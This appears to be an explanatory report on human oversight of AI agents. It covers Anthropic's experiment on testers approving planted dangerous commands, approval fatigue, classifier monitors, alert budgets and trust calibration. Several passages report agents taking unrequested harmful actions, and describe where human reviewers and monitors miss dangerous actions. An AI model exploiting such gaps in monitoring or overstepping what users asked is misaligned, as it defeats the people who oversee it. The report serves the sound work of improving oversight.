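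Waymo employs human factors specialists. Two of its safety researchers, Trent Victor and Johan Engström, wrote their doctoral theses on drivers' attention. In 2022 Waymo staff published a system for preventing, monitoring and responding to fatigue among the people who supervise its test cars. They also published a model of how quickly an attentive human driver would react to a hazard, as a standard for judging the software. One company doesn't represent a whole industry, and Uber's record in 2018 was much worse, but Waymo's example shows that a developer of fast-changing AI can do human factors work.

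| Explanation | Does it apply to robotaxi developers? | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No outside demand | Partly. No US rule required Waymo's studies, but California can suspend a permit | A specific mandate isn't necessary if regulators can punish a visible failure |
| Focus on the model | Less. Car safety research has included drivers for decades | Supports the explanation |
| No fixed user or setting | Much less. The task is driving, on mapped roads | Consistent with the explanation, but doesn't prove it |
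| Models ship too fast | Yes. The software changes constantly | Weakens the explanation |
| The discipline came late | No. Driving was already one of its main subjects | Supports the explanation |
| AI will take over | Yes. Removing the driver is the whole purpose | Weakens the explanation |

The first row needs some care because US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a robotaxi before it goes on the road. But California requires companies to train their test drivers and can suspend their permits, as it did to Waymo's competitor Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. When a robotaxi hits somebody, there is also a victim, a location and a recording. But when a reviewer approves a bad command, the damage may surface weeks later in somebody else's software, and perhaps nobody will trace it back to the approval.

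Robotaxi developers differ from frontier labs in several ways, so the comparison can't distinguish among the explanations it supports. It counts more strongly against the fourth and sixth explanations, because Waymo met both conditions and still hired human factors specialists.

### Which explanations matter most?

The ranking below is based on how well each explanation fits both the older industries and the robotaxi companies, and on whether it can account for the early years of AI safety as well as the present.

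1. **No outside demand.** This has the broadest support. Specialists have a secure place where someone outside the company can impose a cost for poor human performance, and neither EU nor Californian law yet does so for the reviewers at frontier labs. The robotaxi case suggests that the cost matters more than a specific rule. A further test will come after December 2027. If suppliers of high-risk systems start to hire human factors specialists while frontier labs don't, the case will be stronger.
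2. **The focus on the model.** It explains best why so much voluntary work went into testing models and so little into testing reviewers. For the years before governments took an interest in frontier AI, it probably deserves first place. It ranks second overall because it partly describes the gap it is supposed to explain. The two also reinforce each other, since the EU code's drafters adopted the labs' focus on models.
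3. **A late and doubtful discipline.** Some of its own leading members admit to the first charge, and their answers illustrate the second. The explanation was stronger in 2023 than it is now.
4. **The expectation that AI will take over.** This came too late to explain how the field began, and Waymo's example shows that it needn't keep specialists out. It may well become more important as automated checks replace individual approvals.
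5. **No fixed user or task.** It makes the work harder for general-purpose products, but hardly applies to raters and alert sorters, whose jobs a lab defines itself.
6. **Speed.** Fast releases rule out some long studies. They don't rule out a week of formative tests, and Waymo managed to study its drivers while its software kept changing.

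## What happened when Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands?

In 2026 Anthropic ran the kind of study that frontier labs seldom publish. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command and counted how many refused it. Only 143 did, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic published the results on 7 August, in the article announcing that the classifier would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. The results reflect poorly on the approval prompts that Claude Code had been using, but they do not show how well people would do with a better-designed task.

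### Approval rates before the change

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have been making more sensible requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

Many users had found their own ways to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad. A rule that lets Claude run any Python program, for example, removes the prompt for a harmless script and also for one that wipes a database. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. These users had in effect redesigned the approval task without sorting commands by how much damage each could do.

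### One swapped prompt per session

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment rather than on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

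It isn't entirely clear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption on its chart, which the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog the next day. The difference matters because someone who can't read shell commands will miss dangerous ones however hard they concentrate.

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. With 1,053 people, sampling error alone would put the true rate for similar testers between about 12% and 16%. Willison readily believed that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% through.

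People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the missed commands. If testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands, 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through prompts faster from the start, which would make the effect of session length look larger than it was.

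### What a second check added

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier for each command would have stopped 943 commands. That is a detection rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

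A second check can only help with what the first one misses. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them (about 5%). If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%). A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely reason is that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. A human factors engineer would want to examine the 110 commands that both missed.

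If the first check misses a share *m* of dangerous commands and the second catches a share *h* of those misses, together they catch a share 1 − *m*(1 − *h*) of all dangerous commands. The classifier missed 11%, so *m* = 0.11. The first row below uses the testers' result, and the others are hypothetical.

| Share of the classifier's misses that people catch | Caught by the two together | Commands that get through, out of 1,053 |
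|---|---|---|
| 5% (observed) | 89.6% | 110 |
| 17% (people's overall rate early in a session) | 90.9% | 96 |
| 50% | 94.5% | 58 |
| 75% | 97.2% | 29 |

A person who caught half of the dangerous commands the classifier missed would halve the number that got through. A human check behind a good classifier can therefore still be worth having, but only if the person is much better at catching dangerous commands than these testers were.

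However, nobody in the experiment reviewed only the requests that a classifier had passed on. People who did might read those few requests more carefully, or they might show automation bias and read them less carefully, assuming that the classifier had already dealt with anything dangerous. The table can't show which effect would be larger.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had no stake in the code, so some may have noticed the command and reasonably decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Practitioners in a study by Salerno and colleagues said that how closely they look at an agent's work depends partly on the task's importance and what could go wrong, so people may well take more care with their own projects.

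Other evidence suggests that having something at stake isn't enough to make people review actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The survey measured self-reported habits, not mistakes, and a developer who approves requests to use the internet without close review may still stop a deletion. But the results give little support to the idea that the low catch rate was only a product of the test environment.

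Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven checked everything carefully and the rest checked nothing, or that everyone had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing. In the first case, a company could look for careful reviewers, or find out what they do differently and teach it, but in the second it would have to change the task. Planting several dangerous commands for each tester would help distinguish the two, although a tester who had spotted one would probably guess the study's purpose.

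Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well. The testers probably weren't refusing at random, because real users reject only 3% of prompts, but they may have behaved differently from real users. Signal detection analysis can separate the ability to recognise danger from a general readiness to refuse, but it requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The classifier's result has the same problem, since a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test.

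It is also unclear why the testers approved the commands. Anthropic doesn't report asking them, whereas in a validation test of a medical device, an interviewer would have asked each tester afterwards. Their answers could guide the fix, since a tester who never read the prompt may need fewer prompts, while one who read it but didn't understand it needs a better explanation of what the command does.

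Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. It reports that customers who adopted the automated check on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic intended the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, so the planted commands probably suited it. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which helps, but a replication by researchers with no product to sell would be more convincing. Even so, it is hard to see how these objections could explain most of the gap of 75 percentage points.

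### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. It graded harm on a scale where overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

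These people were working on real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment, but the comparison has its own problems. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so someone about to change a production database might choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, and would then be more likely to cause serious harm in either mode. Many users had also written broad rules, so some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without a prompt. If so, the figure reflects how people set up manual approval as well as how carefully they read the prompts.

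The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm, and the automated check would look slightly worse. Anthropic's article doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. The comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, although it points in the same direction.

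### The new default and the advice that came with it

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, became the default on individual and team plans on 14 August. According to *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, it is now the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. One exception is that sessions still start with manual approval for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Other users can switch back to manual approval at any time.

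Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. It advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which is somewhat awkward given that people in the experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if a developer who looks at one important change a day is far more careful than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. People in the experiment rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do give some requests more thought, but the experiment didn't measure how well they review a rare, important change.

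### Designs the experiment left out

The experiment compared the existing prompt only with a machine. A human factors team would probably also have compared it with other ways of involving a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several, including reviewing plans before the agent carries them out and flagging irreversible actions.

One option is to change what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

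Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a prompt designed to fix this kind of problem. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. The redesigned prompt shows the user's original instruction, where the file came from and what sending it would do.

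Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with the redesigned one. With the redesigned prompt, they also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further gain from the redesigned layout was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 20 people, and half the requests in the test were dangerous, a far higher share than real users see.

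Better information also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 100 prompts a day, the extra reading would take about 28 minutes, so prompts like this are probably practical only if people see fewer of them.

However, fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. In an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

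| How people supervised the assistant | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passed on the actions it didn't allow itself | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Yan couldn't determine why. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for much fatigue to develop, so the study doesn't show what fewer prompts would do for someone who sees hundreds.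 The study also added participants to the last group after the initial random assignment.

People asked to approve each action in Yan's study caught more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were very different, since Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and more than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested. Still, the contrast is a reason to treat 13.6% as the result for one task and one prompt, not a general limit on human attention.

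Grouping by consequence might work better if the company, rather than each user, decided which actions need human review. Before auto mode was available, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype along these lines. According to Anthropic, the prototype approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent anything sensitive to a colleague on Slack. Someone who would otherwise face 100 prompts a day would get about ten and could spend several minutes on each. Anthropic gives no figures for how many dangerous actions the reviewers caught.

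Salerno and colleagues add that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just have been tired. They also recommend telling users whether they can undo an action, and letting them reject a whole approach as well as a single step.

Plans are the other obvious candidate because users already reject so many of them. But a user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong software library, and still overlook a step that deletes customer records. Researchers could test whether users catch dangerous steps by planting one in a plan, just as Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a session.

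Anthropic had enough testers to compare several of these designs at once. About 263 people could have tried each of four versions: the ordinary prompt, fewer prompts, prompts grouped by consequence, and plans. If one design had raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 23%, a comparison with the ordinary prompt would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

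## What would workload and vigilance studies change about human review?

Anthropic's experiment measured how many dangerous commands people approved, but not how demanding they found the work, or whether they could tell a dangerous command from a harmless one when they did read it. Human factors researchers have ways to measure both, and they have studied for more than 75 years why people who watch for rare events miss them.

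### Measuring workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the 1980s. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland reviewed ratings of ten possible workload factors from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The final questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.

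Participants rate a task on each scale from 0 to 100. According to NASA's manual, they also compare the scales two at a time, in 15 pairs, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of the ratings multiplied by their weights, divided by 15. Someone who sorts alerts might answer like this (the numbers are invented):

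| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Effort | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 1,000 ÷ 15, or about 67. A plain average of the ratings would be 51, because it gives the physical demand of sitting at a desk the same weight as time pressure. Judging by the weights, this person probably needs extra time per alert more than a clearer screen.

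Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth collecting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the full version because it offers more insight for a reasonable burden on participants. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2022), in *Weight watchers*, object that the paired comparisons don't let people say directly that two scales matter equally. Someone who thinks all six matter equally can't express that at all, since 15 choices don't divide evenly among six scales.

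A bigger problem for oversight is that low workload can be a bad sign, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading will truthfully report an easy job. Hossain and colleagues, using the plain average, measured a workload of 27 for their ordinary approval prompt and 43 for the redesigned one, which more than halved unsafe approvals. A lab that picked the prompt with the lowest workload would have picked the least safe one. The TLX also no longer has a scale for fatigue. Its developers dropped that scale from an earlier version because they found fatigue irrelevant to workload, so a study of tired reviewers has to measure fatigue separately.

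Another method is to give people a second, simpler task and see how much attention they have left for it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched a dial for rare signals and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over time, they missed more signals on the dial and responded to the light more slowly. They did best on the dial when they responded quickly to the light. A lab could do something similar by showing a small mark now and then on an alert sorter's screen. However, the extra task uses some of the attention it is meant to measure, so it suits a simulation better than live work.

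Physiological signs such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements don't depend on what people say about themselves. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) reports that combinations of these signs can estimate workload with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but this takes body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which few raters working from home would accept. The signs are also ambiguous, since a fast heartbeat may come from coffee, and an eye tracker can show that someone looked at a command but not that they understood it.

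Conklin and colleagues would instead estimate workload from a person's surroundings. Their example is a sailor who handles cybersecurity alerts on a submarine along with other duties. The submarine already records how many vessels it is tracking and how often it manoeuvres, and their system would infer from this how busy the sailor is. A lab could estimate a reviewer's workload from the length of the queue, the hours since their last break and the number of agents they are supervising. Conklin and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they call its central claim a hypothesis.

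### Why people miss rare events

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a dial with a pointer that moved in small steps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double jump. Participants watched it for up to two hours and reported the double jumps. Their detection rate reliably fell after the first half hour.

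Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call in the middle of the task, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even early in a session. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's first study of the problem, in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. It happens partly because people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is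 there.

Many obvious remedies fail. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at yet. A compulsory five-second delay on an approval prompt might fail for similar reasons.

These experiments mostly use letters, dials and X-ray images, whereas a reviewer has to read a command and work out what it would do. Klein and Feltmate themselves see "a degree of unreality" in much of the research. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to AI oversight, but the direction of the effect probably can be, because the people in Anthropic's test saw only one dangerous command each, and those who saw it late in a session caught it less often. Tests in which half the requests are dangerous, such as Hossain and colleagues', therefore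 probably overstate how many a reviewer would catch at work.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by getting better at recognising them or by refusing more commands of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each command seems dangerous to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer refuses any command that seems more dangerous than a personal threshold. Dangerous commands seem more alarming on average, but some harmless ones seem just as alarming as some dangerous ones, so any threshold lets some dangerous commands through or stops some harmless ones.

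Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average dangerous prompt and the average harmless one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Response bias, written c, describes where the threshold lies:

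c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c towards refusing. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a hit rate alone is misleading because it falls when people become less able to see the difference or more reluctant to raise an alarm.

Anthropic's figures can illustrate the calculation, though the 13.6% hit rate is for paid testers and the 3% rejection rate is for real Claude Code users. Because nearly all real requests are presumably harmless, 3% can stand in for the false alarm rate. z(13.6%) is about −1.10 and z(3%) is about −1.88, so d′ is about 0.8. The bias c is about 1.5, a strong lean towards approving.

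To catch half the dangerous commands with the same sensitivity, such a reviewer would have to refuse about 22% of harmless prompts. The table shows how that percentage falls as sensitivity rises. The middle two rows use sensitivities calculated from Hossain and colleagues' results.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Harmless prompts refused to catch 50% of dangerous ones | Harmless prompts refused to catch 90% |
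|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the illustration above) | 22% | 69% |
| 1.3 (Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt) | 10% | 51% |
| 1.8 (their redesigned prompt) | 4% | 31% |
| 3.0 (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 4% |

Telling people to be careful is therefore a poor remedy. At best it lowers their threshold for refusing, and a user who had to refuse a fifth of an agent's requests would soon switch the prompts off. Better information raises sensitivity, the ability to tell bad requests from good ones, so people can catch more bad requests without refusing as many overall. The redesigned prompt seems to have raised sensitivity, but it also made people more willing to refuse, with the response criterion c falling from about 0.75 to 0.2.

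The calculation assumes that people read every prompt. A reviewer who read only one prompt in seven, and recognised every danger in those, would also catch about 14%, but a better explanation of each command wouldn't help them catch more.

Vigilance researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these problems causes the decline over time. Klein and Feltmate find support for lower sensitivity, a more cautious threshold and spells when people stop paying attention altogether, and they doubt that there is a single explanation. The causes are especially hard to separate when false alarms are already close to zero, because their rate can hardly fall further. This may be the case when reviewers reject only 3% of what they see.

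The evidence on rare targets is clearer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that rarity mainly makes people readier to say nothing is there, not less able to see the target. They also describe studies in which feedback after each decision strengthened this tendency, apparently because it kept confirming how rare the targets were. This complicates Mackworth's finding that feedback helps. A message saying "this was harmless" after every approval could teach reviewers to stop looking.

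### A queue of 209 alerts

Suppose the AI agents at a company take 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are dangerous. An automated monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones, so it raises about 209 alerts, nine real and 200 false. Harmless actions are so much more common that 96% of the alerts are false, even though the monitor classifies 98% of actions correctly. Reading the alerts at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours.

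One reviewer working for eight hours without a pause would get through 96 of the alerts. If the order were random, these would include about four of the nine real ones. The reviewer could see all nine by spending a little over two minutes on each alert, but might then recognise fewer of them.

The company could also set an alert budget by working out how many alerts its reviewers can read properly and adjusting the monitor to fit. By the formula above, the monitor's d′ is about 3.3, so if the company raised the threshold until there were only 96 alerts a day, the monitor would flag about 83% of dangerous actions.

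| Monitor setting | Alerts a day | Real alerts among them | Real alerts one reviewer reaches in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 209 | 9 | about 4 |
| Higher threshold | 96 | about 8 | about 8 |

The monitor misses slightly more, but the reviewer sees twice as many dangerous actions. Sorting the original queue by risk score and reading from the top would achieve the same thing.

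The company could instead hire more reviewers. If each read alerts for four hours a day, it would need five to cover all 209. Reviewers would then see about two more dangerous actions every three days than with the higher threshold. The extra hiring is clearly worthwhile if a missed action could leak the company's source code, but less clearly so if it could delete a file that has a backup.

The direct evidence for alert budgets is thin. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes on the first 25 alerts, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further alert, down to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. But the simulation assumed the fatigue that produced this result, and real reviewers also make mistakes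 when they are fresh. An experiment that gave reviewers queues of different lengths, with known dangerous actions in each, would measure how reliability changes with the number of alerts.

There is more evidence that long queues exist. Conklin and colleagues cite figures from the security company Vectra AI showing that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day in 2023 and couldn't deal with 67% of them. Teams considered 83% of the alerts false. Vectra sells products meant to reduce this burden, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but hospitals have similar trouble. Between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, and staff respond more slowly to the real ones as a result.

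### Shifts, breaks and rotation

Mackworth's results support short spells of review with breaks between them. In the experiment with the dial and the flashing light, an interruption of only 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A lab could easily try alternating alert sorting with other work. This would be harder with coding agents, because prompts appear whenever the agent needs a response, but the program could at least stop sending routine requests to someone who has just answered 50.

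Breaks may not help with habits that form over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell by half. People also left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

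The reviewers may have been right to relax, since the agents received updates during the year and may have been writing better code. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule this out. They think habit is the more likely explanation because people who approved more also tended to comment less, but reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code were better.

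Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check after a long run of approvals. The drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer knows less about the project. Checking after long runs could work for code review, where well under half of decisions are approvals, but it would work much less well for permission prompts. At an approval rate of 97%, 30 decisions in a row have about a 40% chance of all being approvals, even if the user reads every prompt.

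### Planted test cases

Airports have a more direct way to check whether screeners are paying attention. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take further training. Becker and colleagues write that many countries require the system.

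Planted cases may also help reviewers detect real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for the letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Some students also saw 50 extra displays with a T, scattered among 250 ordinary ones, and learned after each whether they had been right. These students found more of the real Ts, with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the extra Ts helped by making Ts seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less.

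The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When participants looked for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. A lab that planted only commands to delete databases might therefore get reviewers who are good at spotting deletions but no better at noticing an agent that sends out passwords. The lab would have to vary the planted cases and add new ones as it learned of new failures.

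Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planting is much cheaper than a second reader, so it could be the better choice even if the two work equally well.

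The stronger argument for planting is that it measures performance. In the alert example, nobody would know how many of the nine real alerts the reviewers had wrongly dismissed. Planting ten more a day would add 50 minutes of daily reading and give the company 200 known cases after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 160 of them, their true hit rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 74% and 85%.

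### Grouping decisions by consequence

Conklin and colleagues describe submarine alerts that arrive in a single list, where a sign that an intruder has taken control of a computer might appear next to a notice about outdated printer software. The crew can't fix some of these problems at sea, and other alerts never clear. People who see such a list every day learn to ignore it. Separating the alerts by how much damage they could signify would let the crew ignore minor ones without also missing signs of an intruder.

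Signal detection theory offers another reason to group decisions this way, since each group can have its own threshold. At a d′ of 0.8, a reviewer has to stop 69% of harmless requests to catch 90% of dangerous ones, and nobody would tolerate that for every request. But only about 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy appeared to be irreversible. A reviewer who applied the strict threshold only to those would stop fewer than six of every thousand actions. The software would need to identify irreversible actions correctly, and some serious harms, such as a slow leak of data, may not look irreversible.

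Experiments offer only modest support so far. Hossain and colleagues' consequence-based layout had no clear advantage over a plain log, and when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design. In Yan's study, users wrote rules that also grouped actions by consequence, and these did no better than individual approvals.

### Oversight as a job

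Reviewers also need a reason to keep paying attention. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 people with experience of marking students' work had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer but soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless.

The participants then designed screens to steer them away from it. All four groups sorted the answers so that reviewers could concentrate on a few, such as students just below the pass mark. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it encouraged people to mark them all, and one separated finding errors from correcting them. These ideas suit alert sorting and sampling better than permission prompts, where the agent has to wait for an answer. The designs were also paper sketches,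 and nobody tested whether they helped people find more errors.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied a real oversight job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything.

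In the ninth week the researchers made six changes. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also got comments on their feedback, a way to save conversations for later and a way to message students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. The tutors liked seeing their feedback have an effect, but one revision wasn't enough to convince them that their work mattered. Afterwards, most reported a greater sense of mastery, but all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so.

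The study included only eight people, who used the new screens for about three weeks, so it can't show whether such changes last. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. The tutors sometimes gave contradictory feedback because nobody had told them how the assistant was supposed to behave. A better screen can't solve that problem, and Faas and colleagues argue that the organisation has to set the standard.

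The same problem affects every hit rate in AI oversight. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judged the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Before a lab can plant a test case or count a miss, it has to decide which actions its reviewers should stop.

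## What would trust calibration studies change about what reviewers are shown?

People who oversee AI often see another AI system's assessment along with the case they are judging. Someone sorting alerts may see a severity score, and a rater may see a draft fact-check. This can make reviewers more accurate, or lead them to repeat the AI's mistakes. Human factors researchers first studied the problem with autopilots and factory controllers, and a Google DeepMind team has since tested nine ways of showing raters an AI fact-checker's work.

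### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

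Besides calibration, Lee and See want trust to have two other qualities. Resolution means that trust changes noticeably when the machine's ability changes. Specificity means that people trust the machine for a particular function or at a particular moment, not as a whole. Someone who lets a coding agent rename variables unsupervised but checks every change to a database has specific trust. Their trust wouldn't be specific if they gave every request the same quick glance, even if that was about the right amount of checking on average.

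A questionnaire about trust can't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because trust is only one cause of reliance. A reviewer may doubt an AI system and still follow it because they are busy, or because they doubt themselves more. In one study that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught more of its failures than low scorers did (53.4% versus 18.7%). The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. Appearances also affect trust ratings. Lee and See cite a finding that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, so a lab that measured only trust might choose a display because it looked professional.

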